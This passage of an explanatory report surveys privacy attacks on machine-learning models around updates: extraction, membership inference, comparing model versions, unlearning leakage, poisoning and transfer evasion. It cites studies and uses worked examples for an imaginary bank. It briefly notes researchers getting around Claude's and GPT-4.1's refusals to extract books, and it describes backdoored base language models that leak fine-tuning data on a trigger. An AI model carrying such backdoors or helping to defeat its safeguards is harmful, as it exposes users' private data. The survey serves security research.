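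A single attempt can miss text that the model would produce on another try. If the model produces the right continuation with probability p, the probability of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, about 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it.

The test can also overstate memorisation, because a capable model can guess some text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this with OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 comparable passages from after its cutoff date. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it completed 7.5% of the training passages, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the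 figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The evidence is stronger when the text is harder to predict. Longer text usually is, but a correct card number would also be persuasive evidence despite being short.

The same paper separates what a model has memorised from what an attacker could realistically extract. For each book tested on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, it measured how high the probability of unseen text could go, using a book that the same author published after the model was trained. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 queries. Some of the remaining passages were so improbable that sampling them would take longer than the age of the universe. A failed extraction test therefore doesn't show that a record has left no trace in the parameters.

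Commercial models usually have safeguards against reproducing their training data, but these do not always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model a short opening from a book and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only closely matching passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around refusals by Claude and GPT-4.1, but not by the other two.

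These are the best runs under different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models, and newer models have since replaced all four. Most of the runs on other books recovered 10% or less. Famous books are also easier to extract because copies and quotations of them are all over the internet, whereas a customer's case note might appear in a dataset only once. Still, the experiment shows that a model can store a long text almost in full while its safeguards normally keep users from seeing it.

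### Pretrained and fine-tuned language models

Even strong membership inference performs poorly on text that a model has seen only once among millions of documents. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to run LiRA at this scale. Their largest experiment drew on 100 million web documents. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 means guessing. When the models trained once on an amount of text suited to their size, the highest AUC was 0.699, and the largest model's was 0.553.

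Attacks often did better in other studies because the researchers had used older documents as members and newer ones as non-members. An attack could then succeed by recognising the period a text came from.

Hayes and colleagues found that repeating training data made models more vulnerable to attack. They trained one model once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. The attack's AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second.

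They also found that membership inference and extraction can give different results. Of the 1,000 documents that LiRA ranked highest on one model, 713 were in the training data. But extracting even the easiest of these would have taken over 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. So passing one kind of test is no evidence that a model would pass the other.

Fine-tuning, which a maintenance team is more likely to do, is much worse for privacy. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 news passages and tried to distinguish these from 10,000 others. Their attack needs no shadow models and compares the fine-tuned model's probabilities with the original model's, only at places where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. Training raises the probability of the correct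 token most where that probability was low, so a passage from the training data is easiest to detect at these places.

The fine-tuning method made a large difference. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters, while LoRA leaves them fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

| Model | Members found after full fine-tuning | Members found after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 33.1% | 0.1% |
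| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 98.1% | 4.3% |

All these figures are at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among the 101,000 candidates, an attack as strong as the one on the fully fine-tuned Llama-2 would produce 981 true hits and 100 false ones. This is far more serious than any result in the CIFAR-10 table. The attacker needs token probabilities and the original model, but many companies fine-tune models that anyone can download. Ilić and colleagues tested only one LoRA configuration, so the low figures for LoRA may not hold for other configurations.

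Each further pass over the data increased the leakage. In a separate test on GPT-2-XL, the attack found 54% of members after one pass and 90% after three, at a false-positive rate of 1%. A team training a model on 3,000 new case notes has a reason to make several passes, because one pass may barely change the model's behaviour.

### Why recent records are more exposed

Later training can gradually hide what a model learned from earlier records. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they had seen some test records. They then trained both models further on ordinary data and measured how long an attack could still tell them apart. They consider a record forgotten after k training steps if a chosen attack succeeds no more often than a chosen limit.

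Researchers planted made-up phrases in a speech-recognition model's training data, twenty times each, and removed them after 50,000 steps. After another 10,000 steps the phrases were about 330 times harder to guess, and after 40,000 more they were nearly as hard to guess as phrases that were never in the training data. Repetition slowed this forgetting considerably. In an image model, pictures that had appeared ten times were easier to identify after 20,000 further steps than pictures that had appeared once were after 200.

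A monthly update gives the model little time to forget new data. If the bank fine-tunes on its 20,000 new transactions in batches of 256, each pass takes 79 steps, so the model will have trained on every one of those transactions within the last 79 steps before release, however many passes it makes. The experiments suggest that useful forgetting takes thousands of steps. Customers whose payments arrived this month are therefore at greater risk than those whose payments the bank used years ago.

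Retraining from scratch spreads the risk more evenly, but it reuses the old records, so the model never goes long enough without them to forget them. A 12-month window has the same effect, because each transaction goes through twelve training runs before it drops out.

Forgetting also depends on what the attacker knows. Jagielski and colleagues showed that someone who has the whole training dataset and knows the exact order of the batches can repeat the training run with and without a record and see which result matches the trained model. On a small image task, this attack identified records from the fifth pass with 97% accuracy after dozens of further passes. An outsider would struggle to do this, but a maintainer with the data and the training logs might be able to.

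Newer tests support the recency effect but complicate it. Hayes and colleagues found that documents from late in training were generally easier to identify, although length also mattered. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), memorisation rises sharply at the end of training, and memory of earlier data fades unless the model sees it again. But models also absorb text especially readily 10–20% of the way through training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces some of the forgetting to conflict between updates. In the Pythia family of language models, updates from other training data moved the parameters away from the values needed to reproduce repeated passages, which helps explain why models need so many repetitions to memorise them.

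Faint traces of training data can remain in a model long after individual records can no longer be identified. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested a Pythia model that had trained for 70,000 steps and then for another 70,000. Using 40,000 samples, the test could still detect the order of the earlier data with overwhelming statistical confidence. *Fresh in memory* (2025) found that language models' internal activity also indicates how recently they learned something, and that this signal survives long further training. These results don't let an attacker read an old record, but they make it unwise to assume that a few months of updates will delete old data.

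### Tampering that makes a model leak more

In the Cursor case, a loss of confidentiality led to a loss of integrity. The reverse can also happen, when someone who can alter the code, the data or the starting model uses that access to make the finished model leak training data.

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) studies malicious training code. The data owner runs the code privately and checks only that the resulting model is accurate. The code hides training data in the model, for instance in the last digits of its parameters, which barely affect the predictions. A model with 10 million parameters and one spare byte in each can carry 100,000 transactions of 100 bytes. For attackers who can only query the model, the researchers wrote code that also trained it on invented inputs whose labels encoded the stolen data. Querying the model with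 those inputs later returned the data piece by piece. The owner's accuracy tests wouldn't necessarily reveal either method.

Poisoned records can expose other people's records. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) tested for a record by adding wrongly labelled copies of it to the training data. The copies push the model towards the wrong answer, so the real record, if present, changes the model's output much more than usual, which makes membership inference easier. Altering less than 0.1% of the training data made some inference attacks 10 to 100 times more effective. At the bank, 0.1% would be about 1,000 rows. The attacker must already know the target record, but a corrupt investigator who can change labels might well know it.

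A company that fine-tunes a downloaded base model is trusting whoever supplied it. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered base models so that parts of the network would react to a single fine-tuning example, store it in the parameters and then stop changing. Anyone who later obtained the fine-tuned parameters could read the example back. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, only needed to query the fine-tuned model. They trained base models to repeat fine-tuning queries in response to a special instruction, and the behaviour survived fine-tuning by someone else. In a practical setting, they recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries exactly.

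The researchers ran these experiments on their own models, and the results don't show how often anyone does this in practice. They do undermine reassuring measurements like those in the CIFAR-10 table, which are reliable only if nobody has tampered with the training code, the records or the base model. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the output of training, still restricts leakage through poisoned records, but it offers no protection if the code that was supposed to apply it is malicious.

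## What comparing two model versions reveals

An attacker who sees a model before and after an update can learn things that neither version reveals alone. Comparing the two cancels out much of what both learned from the unchanged records, so the remaining differences come mostly from records that the owner added, corrected or deleted. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) calls someone who makes this comparison a snapshot attacker. The attack described earlier also compared two versions, a fine-tuned language model and the public model it started from.

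An average, about the simplest model there is, shows why comparing two versions helps. Suppose the imaginary bank publishes the average of all payments in its training dataset. In June the average is €40.00 over 1,000,000 payments, and in July it is €40.10 over 1,020,000. Multiplying each average by its count gives totals of €40,000,000 and €40,902,000, so the 20,000 new payments add up to €902,000 and average €45.10. If the bank had added only one payment, the same subtraction would have given that payment's exact amount.

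Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022) prove a more general version of this in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*. They consider the case where each record has more features than there are new records, but far fewer than there are records in total. Someone with both averages can then tell whether a given record was among the new ones, while someone with only the later average can't reliably tell whether the record was included at all.

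Several people at the bank can easily compare two versions of the model. A tester who runs a candidate model alongside the live one sees exact scores from both for every transaction, and a storage administrator can read the whole archive of old snapshots. Outsiders can also compare versions, even if they never have access to both at the same time. If a company puts its model on customers' phones, anyone can keep a copy and wait for the next release. An attacker who can only send queries can save the answers and repeat the queries after the update.

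### Finding text that the owner added

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues looked for phrases whose probability rose most between two versions of a language model. If M is the old model and M′ the new one, the differential score of a phrase with tokens t₁ to tₙ is

DS(t₁…tₙ) = Σᵢ [M′(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁) − M(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁)]

Each term in the score is the rise in the probability of one token, given the tokens before it, so a five-token phrase can score at most 5. Suppose a three-token phrase from the bank's case notes had token probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 before an update and 0.11, 0.72 and 0.85 after it. Its score is 0.10 + 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.60. A relative score divides each rise by the old probability, giving 10 + 35 + 16 = 61. The researchers found that the relative score is more robust to random differences between training runs.

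The attacker can find the phrase without guessing it first, by building it one word at a time. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, too many to score individually. The search therefore keeps the highest-scoring beginnings, extends each with every possible next word, and again keeps only the best. It can miss a phrase that starts with unremarkable words, because it may drop the beginning before reaching the revealing part.

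To measure how well this works, the researchers planted five-word phrases in one model's training data but not the other's. One phrase made entirely of rare words was "nurses nervously trusted incompetent graduates". The table shows the scores for a small language model trained on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments.

| Words in the planted phrase | 1 token in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
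|---|---|---|---|
| All rare | 2.83 | 3.91 | 3.96 |
| From rare to common | 0.42 | 3.66 | 3.98 |
| A mixture | 0.23 | 3.04 | 3.92 |
| From common to rare | 0.74 | 1.59 | 2.89 |

The column headings give the planted phrase's share of the training data. At one token in 100,000, even phrases of mixed words stood out clearly. The paper also reports a strong signal at one in a million, but in this model only the phrase made of rare words produced one. The pattern was similar in a model with a different architecture, and weaker in one trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text.

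The results were less clear with real messages. The researchers retrained the Reddit model from scratch after adding messages from a hockey newsgroup, equal to about 1% of the original data. A search without any hint produced "National Hockey League champions" among its top phrases, but also "Intention you lecture me". In a similar experiment with a newsgroup on Middle Eastern politics, seven of the ten phrases they examined never appeared word for word in the messages. The search therefore reveals the topics people discussed more reliably than their exact words.

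The attacker could usually recover exact sentences only by knowing how they began. Given the word "Turkey", a search comparing the two models returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result, although the sentence occurred only six times in the added messages. A search using only the updated model did not rank it in the top 10,000. A sentence that occurred three times ranked first only after the attacker supplied four of its five words. In the bank's case notes, a customer's name would be an obvious beginning to try.

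### Working out what a classifier has just learned

The bank's fraud model returns a score, so the attacker has to infer what data the owner added from changes in the scores. Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) did this with image classifiers in *Updates-Leak*. They sent the same 100 pictures to a classifier before and after an update and recorded how each of the ten class probabilities changed, which gave 1,000 numbers. They then trained a second network, using 10,000 updates of a shadow model, to infer the added data from those numbers.

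When the owner had added a single picture from CIFAR-10, the attack identified its label correctly 96% of the time, against about 10% for guessing. On handwritten digits it was right 68% of the time. It could also reconstruct the CIFAR-10 picture approximately, with less than half the error of a random picture with the same label. With 100 added pictures, it identified the most common label only 29% of the time, and its reconstructions of the whole set were blurry, although they were still closer to the originals than typical pictures from the attacker's own data. An update of 100 records revealed the general make-up of the additions much better than any one of them.

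Membership inference determines only whether the update included a given record. Jagielski and colleagues compute an ordinary membership score on each version and combine the two by subtraction or division. They use a model that takes one small training step on one new record to show why neither method is always best. If the model computes an average and its loss is the squared distance to the record, a step of size η multiplies the loss by (1 − 2η)². A step of 0.1 always leaves 64% of the loss, so the ratio identifies the record perfectly. If the loss is the plain distance, the same step subtracts exactly η, so the difference identifies the record instead.

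A model trained on 1,000 small pictures of clothing was updated with 10 more. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, the best attack on the new version alone was right about 52% of the time, and the best attack using both versions was right 79% of the time. When the update contained 320 pictures, the accuracy of the best attack using both versions fell to 70%. The gain from using both versions was much smaller on a dataset of shoppers' purchases, which resembles the bank's data more closely. With plain loss as the score, accuracy on that dataset rose from 51% to at most 58% for the smallest update.

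These figures also somewhat overstate how well a real attacker would do. In the most successful setting, the attacker sets the threshold using a large batch of candidates, half of which are in the update. The researchers call that assumption strong, though setting the threshold with a shadow model often worked about as well.

A snapshot attacker who sees only whether each version classifies a record correctly may gain nothing from the old version. Jagielski and colleagues prove this assuming that the old model does equally well on the new records and on comparable unseen ones, and that the new model does better on the records it trained on. At the bank, the old version would therefore help a tester, who sees exact scores, much more than a shopper.

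Comparing a model across several updates can also reveal when a record was added. On CIFAR-10, with eight updates of 250 pictures each, the attack was right 38% of the time about both whether a picture was in any update and which one, compared with 6% for guessing. For a hospital's model, the month a patient's record was added may be close to the month of diagnosis.

Concept drift, the usual reason for retraining a fraud model, can increase this exposure. In one experiment, the "vehicle" pictures changed from aeroplanes to cars and the "animal" pictures from cats to birds. As the share of new types in the update grew from 20% to 100%, the attack's accuracy against a model trained only on the new pictures rose from 56% to 69%. When the change was milder, from cars to trucks and cats to dogs, the attack's accuracy fell. The researchers conclude that a model facing a drastic change has to fit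 the new records closely. Customers may therefore be most exposed when their records come from the month in which criminals switch to a new method.

### Inferring a corrected value

Maintenance often changes records already in the dataset. Hui, Farokhi and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Information Leakage from Data Updates in Machine Learning Models*, studied an attacker who knows everything about a record except one value that the owner has just corrected. The attacker tries every possible value, measures both model versions' confidence in the record's true label, and picks the value for which that confidence rose most from the old version to the new.

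The attack was tested on loan records from the American company LendingClub. The changed value was the borrower's state, which had 51 possible values. When one record's state changed from California to New York, a common value, the attack identified the new state 6% of the time. When it changed to South Dakota, which made up 0.2% of the data, the attack succeeded 65% of the time. The attack that used only the new model succeeded 0% of the time in both cases.

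People with unusual values therefore face the greater risk, as they did in ordinary membership inference. However, some of the difference between the two states may come from the attack itself. Hui and colleagues noticed that the single-model attack guessed rare values far too often, and that the two-model attack still did this to some extent.

Making the same correction many times usually helped the attacker. When 10 records changed from California to New York, the success rate rose from 6% to 29%, and with 100 records it reached 48%. One of the four changes tested did worse with 100 records than with 10, but each 100-record figure comes from only ten trials. At the bank, an engineer who repairs the currency field in 700 foreign payments makes this kind of repeated correction.

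Finding out which records had changed was harder. The researchers took 1,000 census records of married people and changed 100 of them to divorced. Given 100 guesses, the attack found 20 of the changed records, where random guessing would find 10. In a larger test, 2,740 of 27,403 records had changed. The attack found 35% of them but also flagged 26% of the unchanged records, so only about 960 of the roughly 7,400 records it flagged had changed, or 13%, compared with 10% by chance.

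### Finding out whose record the owner deleted

A customer who asks the bank to erase a record presumably wants less exposure. The most thorough response is to retrain the model from scratch without the record, which researchers call exact unlearning. The new version contains nothing learned from that record, but its differences from the old version come from the record and any randomness in training.

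Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested whether an attacker can tell that a record was in the old model's training data but not in the new one's. The attacker sends the record to both versions and passes the two sets of probabilities to a classifier trained using shadow models to recognize deletions. The table gives the AUC for telling deleted records from ones that neither model trained on, where 0.5 again means guessing.

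| Dataset and model | AUC with the old version only | AUC with both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Income, decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Income, neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Location check-ins, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet neural network | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The first row is the most troubling because the decision tree was almost equally accurate on old and new records, and an attacker with only the old model could do no better than guess. Deleting a record can change a tree's branches, which may be why trees were so vulnerable. The results don't support a general rule, because the neural networks in the second and fourth rows revealed almost nothing even to someone who had both versions. By default the researchers trained each model on 5,000 records, so one deletion removed 0.02% of the data. One customer's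 payment would be 0.0001% of the bank's data, so its effect is likely to be much smaller.

The attacker in these tests already has the deleted record, but other attacks try to recover a record the attacker has never seen. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), Gao and colleagues developed attacks that infer a deleted record's features and label from the outputs of the two models.

### Recovering a deleted record with linear regression

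For one common type of model, an attacker can calculate the deleted record directly. Linear regression predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a parameter and adding the results. Let X be the table of training records, with one row for each, let y be the column of values to predict, and let β⁺ be the parameters before the deletion. Least-squares training chooses the parameters that satisfy

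XᵀXβ⁺ = Xᵀy

Now the owner deletes a record with features x and value y₀, and retrains. The new parameters β⁻ satisfy

(XᵀX − xxᵀ)β⁻ = Xᵀy − xy₀

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

XᵀX(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y₀ − xᵀβ⁻)x

The bracket on the right is a single number, the new model's error on the deleted record. Multiplying the change in the parameters by XᵀX therefore gives the attacker the deleted record, x, times an unknown number. Regression models normally include a constant feature that equals 1 in every record. The attacker can divide the result by its last entry, which belongs to the constant feature, to remove the unknown number and recover x.

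For example, a bank fits a regression to 25 payments using two features. The features are the payment minus the average, in tens of euros, and the constant 1. The first feature's values sum to zero and their squares sum to 100, so XᵀX is diagonal with entries 100 and 25. The bank then deletes the record (2, 1), a payment €20 above average.

How far the parameters move depends on the record's leverage and residual. The leverage, xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, measures how strongly the record pulls the fitted line towards itself, and here it is 4/100 + 1/25 = 0.08. The residual, the old model's error on the record, is 0.92. Removing the record increases this error to 0.92/(1 − 0.08) = 1. The old parameters therefore exceed the new ones by (2/100, 1/25), or (0.02, 0.04).

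The attacker sees only that change and multiplies it back, computing 100 × 0.02 = 2 and 25 × 0.04 = 1, which gives the deleted record, (2, 1). If the residual had been 0.46, the parameters would have moved by (0.01, 0.02) and the multiplication would have given (1, 0.5). Dividing by the last entry, 0.5, again gives (2, 1). That last entry is also the new model's error on the record, so adding it to the new model's prediction gives y₀.

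An attacker would rarely know XᵀX, since it comes from the private table. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), who developed this attack in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, estimate XᵀX from public records of the same kind. The public sample can be larger or smaller than the private one, because dividing by the constant feature removes the difference in scale. They tested the method on US census records from three states, with models that predict income, and recovered the deleted people's features almost perfectly. The owner had fully retrained the model each time, so the attack did not depend on careless unlearning.

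The researchers also ran LiRA, the strong membership attack described earlier, against single linear models on the same census data, and it did little better than guessing. If the bank had tested only one version, it would have concluded that the model was too simple to reveal anyone, even though comparing the two versions revealed a whole record.

Bertran and colleagues extended the method to logistic regression and other models by approximating how the parameters respond to a deletion. These reconstructions were less exact, but many were still close to the original. The attack requires the parameters of both versions, but that requirement offers little protection for a plain linear regression. If such a model has 20 parameters and returns exact predictions, an attacker can recover the parameters with 20 suitably chosen queries, because each answer gives one equation in the 20 unknowns.

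### Extracting deleted text

Language models are far too complicated for this algebra, but comparing two versions still helps an attacker recover deleted text. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned language models on a dataset and then repeated the fine-tuning from the same public model without a tenth of the data. Their attacker knows how each deleted passage begins and wants the rest. At each step, the attack gives every possible next token the score

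log p_new + w(log p_old − log p_new)

where p_old and p_new are the token's probabilities in the two versions, and w sets how much weight the difference gets. When w is 2, this ranks tokens by p_old²/p_new. Suppose the old model gives "insulin" a probability of 0.4 and "aspirin" 0.5, while the new one gives them 0.1 and 0.5. The old model alone would continue with "aspirin". The combined scores are 1.6 and 0.5, so the attack chooses "insulin", the word that the old model had a particular reason to expect. A filter excludes tokens that the old model considered very unlikely, since for these a tiny change can produce a huge ratio.

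The table shows the share of deleted passages that the attack completed exactly. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2 7B.

| Deleted data and model | New version only | Old version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news, Llama-2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
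| Invented author biographies, Llama-2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Simulated patient records | 0% | 14.0% | 21.0% |

The first column shows that unlearning worked as intended, since someone who has only the new model recovers almost nothing. The second shows that much of the danger comes from the old version, which an attacker could have exploited without any deletion. The difference between the second and third columns is the effect of the deletion itself, which raised the share of patient records the attacker could complete from 14% to 21%. These records were synthetic, and the attacker knew details such as the patient's name, date of birth or date of visit, which a former colleague or relative might also know.

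The gain from comparing the two versions was greatest when the old model had memorised its data only moderately. After more training passes over the data, the old model reproduced more of it unaided, and the comparison added less.

### What published parameters show

For many models, companies publish both a base version and a fine-tuned one, so an attacker can study the change in the parameters directly. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched a large public collection for documents that would have pushed the base model's parameters in the direction they moved. For a model that sorts news stories by topic, training on the selected documents gave 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the real training data. The method finds public texts that have a similar effect in training, so an attacker learns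 what kind of data the owner used but doesn't recover the private texts.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) fed unrelated text to a base model and to a version fine-tuned on a narrow subject. They measured how the two models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text, differed over the first few tokens. When they added that difference to the model's activations as it wrote, it produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data in form and general content. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the effect. If a bank fine-tuned a public model on fraud case notes, this kind of leak would reveal the subject of the notes, and perhaps their usual format, more readily than any customer's details.

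### When an update hides its records

The regression formula also shows why a larger update can protect the people in it. If the bank deletes several records together, multiplying the parameter change by XᵀX gives their sum, with each record weighted by the new model's error on it. The same holds for added records, except that the weights are the old model's errors. After a monthly update of 20,000 payments, the attacker would recover only the weighted sum of all 20,000, which doesn't describe any one customer. Payments that the old model predicted badly would get the most weight, so a very unusual payment could still dominate the sum in a small batch.

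Small updates therefore reveal the most, and updating more often makes each update smaller. If the bank retrained every day, each update would contain about 670 payments instead of 20,000. If it retrained immediately after every erasure request, each update would isolate one customer, which is the situation Bertran and colleagues exploited. Waiting to combine requests would make the customers harder to single out, but it would keep their records in the live model longer.

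How the bank trains its model also affects the risk. Jagielski and colleagues found that with small updates, training only on the new records usually leaked more than training on the whole dataset. With larger updates, the order could reverse. On CIFAR-10, increasing the update from 250 to 8,000 pictures reduced the attack's accuracy by 10 percentage points when the owner trained only on new pictures, but by 2 points when the owner trained on the whole dataset. They advise owners to test both methods on their own data, because the update size at which the order reversed was different for each dataset.

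Padding an update with other data is a much less reliable protection for language models. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues added harmless comments to an update containing a planted phrase, up to the amount the old model had trained on. When they retrained from scratch, the phrase's score barely moved from 3.04. Wu and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated text as they had deleted, and the extraction rate fell only slightly. The number of passages they deleted together also made little difference. A large language model can probably store many phrases separately, whereas a two-parameter regression has to add all its records into two numbers.

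Further training on other data after the private text hid the phrase much better. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues added this stage before giving the attacker the new version, the score fell from 3.27 to 0.26. This fits the earlier evidence on forgetting and suggests that an attacker who misses some intermediate versions learns less.

Chance differences between training runs can also hide a record. A neural network starts from random parameters and sees its data in random order, so two runs on identical data give slightly different models. In their census experiments, Hui and colleagues used the same random seed, the number that fixes these choices, for both versions. The attack did worse with different seeds but still beat the attack on one model. A bank that fixes its seed so that engineers can reproduce a fault also makes it easier for an attacker to compare versions. Linear and logistic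 regression usually don't have these chance differences, because training them to completion leads to the same parameters every time.

None of these conditions amounts to a guarantee of the kind that differential privacy offers, at a cost in accuracy.

### Whether upgrades raise a confidentiality problem

Defending ETSI's upgrades row requires assuming that two model versions together reveal no more than each does separately, and the experiments contradict that assumption. The decision tree that Chen and colleagues tested and the linear regressions both looked safe when attacked one version at a time, but neither was safe when an attacker could use both versions.

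Confidentiality therefore belongs in the upgrades row. Without it, a bank that followed the table would examine each candidate model separately, and every one might pass. The bank would also have no reason to ask who can see two versions at once. At the imaginary bank, most of the people who maintain the model can, because about four candidates are under observation at any time and older snapshots are kept in the archive.

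## How a leaked dataset helps an attacker

Comparing model versions requires some access to the model. Someone who has only copied the training dataset, perhaps from a backup or with a supplier's key, can't query the bank's fraud model or change anything the bank stores. But the thief can train another model on the dataset and use it to start working out which fraudulent payments the bank's model would let through. Stealing training data can therefore threaten the model's integrity even if the data contains no working credentials like those in the Cursor traces.

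### Practising on a substitute model

A substitute model is one that an attacker trains to behave like the owner's. A fraudster who experiments on the bank's live model risks losing a card and leaves a record with every attempt. With a substitute, the fraudster can try a million combinations of amount, time and merchant on a private computer before making one real payment.

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The attack transfers if an input prepared on the substitute model also fools the real one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes transfer attacks as the most realistic kind of evasion. An owner can hide the real model's parameters and limit the number of queries, but neither measure stops an attacker from preparing inputs on a substitute.

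It isn't obvious that two separately trained models should share weaknesses. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain it with gradients. The gradient here is a list of numbers showing how fast a model's loss on a record rises as each feature changes. Let g be the real model's gradient and ĝ the substitute's. An attacker who can move the record only a small distance ε does best on the substitute by moving it in the direction of ĝ. The real model's loss then rises by about

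ε (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients.

Suppose that g is (3, 4), which has length 5, and that ε is 0.1. An attacker who held the real model could raise its loss by 0.5. The rise would be 0.48 with a substitute whose gradient is (4, 3), and zero with one whose gradient is (4, −3). A substitute can therefore be a poor copy in many respects and still be useful, as long as the changes that push it towards a mistake also push the real model towards one.

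The attacker can't choose the length of g in the formula, because it depends on the real model. Simpler models tend to have shorter gradients than more complex ones of the same type. The attacker also benefits from using a simple substitute, because a complex one has weak points that come from the particular sample it trained on, and these are less likely to exist in the real model.

Demontis and colleagues tested whether attacks prepared on substitute classifiers transfer to real ones, using images of handwritten eights and nines. They trained the real classifiers on 5,900 images and the substitutes on 5,900 different ones, and the attacker never queried the real classifiers. Attacks prepared on simple substitutes transferred well, and about equally well when the substitutes had only 20% of their data, or 1,180 images. The attacker had none of the real training data, which raises the question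 of how much stealing it would help.

### How much the real records add

*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) compares attackers with and without the target's data. The researchers collected about two million images from the web and trained substitute models on some of them, using at most 25 categories. The targets were standard image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, to recognise 1,000 categories. Attacks prepared on groups of three or four of the larger substitutes lowered the targets' accuracy by 54 to 58 percentage points. When the substitutes had the same training data and categories as the targets, the drop was 58 to 72 points. For the three groups of network types tested both ways, using the targets' data and categories increased the drop by 4, 10 and 14 points.

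Even these gains overstate the value of the records, because the better-informed attacker also knew all 1,000 categories. With one group of three substitutes trained on web images, increasing the number of categories from 2 to about 25 raised the damage from 34 points to 54.

Jalwana and colleagues also point out that most earlier studies of transfer gave the substitute and the target overlapping training data. That overlap exaggerates the danger from an attacker without the target's data, but it is fairly realistic for one who has stolen the dataset. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the common practice of preparing attacks on a single unprotected image model can also overestimate how well they transfer.

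The real data seems to matter more when an attacker wants precise control over the output. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes an attacker whose dataset and assumptions about the parameters both differed from the owner's. This attacker could shift the model's average prediction about as well as a fully informed one with small changes to the input, but did much worse with larger changes. The attacker never succeeded in controlling the whole spread of predictions.

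### The FAIL framework

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, proposed the FAIL framework, which separates the knowledge and power an attacker may have into features, algorithm, instances and leverage. For the fraud model, the features are the facts about a payment that the model uses, such as its amount and merchant. The algorithm is the training method, and the instances are the training records. Leverage is which features the attacker can change. A fraudster can choose when to pay and how much, but can't easily change a customer's ten-year account history.

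The researchers reduced one of the four at a time and measured how often three attacks worked. The first altered handwritten digits so that a trained classifier would mistake them for a particular wrong digit. The other two poisoned training data, one for a picture classifier and the other for a detector of malicious Android apps, so that the resulting model would misjudge one chosen picture or app. The table shows the share of attempts that would have worked on the owner's model.

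| Training records the attacker had | Altered digits | Poisoned picture classifier | Poisoned malware detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with full knowledge of the system | 80% | 74% | 50% |
| Only some of the owner's | 18% (had 70%) | 76% (had 70%) | 27% (had 10%) |
| 80% of the owner's, plus similar ones | 18–19% | 68–74% | not tested |
| Only similar ones | not tested | not tested | 24–39% |

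The first column is weaker evidence for secrecy than it looks. Losing 30% of the records cut the attacker's success from 80% to 18%, but that fall combines the effect of missing records with the effect of not having the model itself. The fully informed attacker had exactly the same success on the practice model as on the real one, which suggests that the two were identical, while the other attackers had to train their own practice models.

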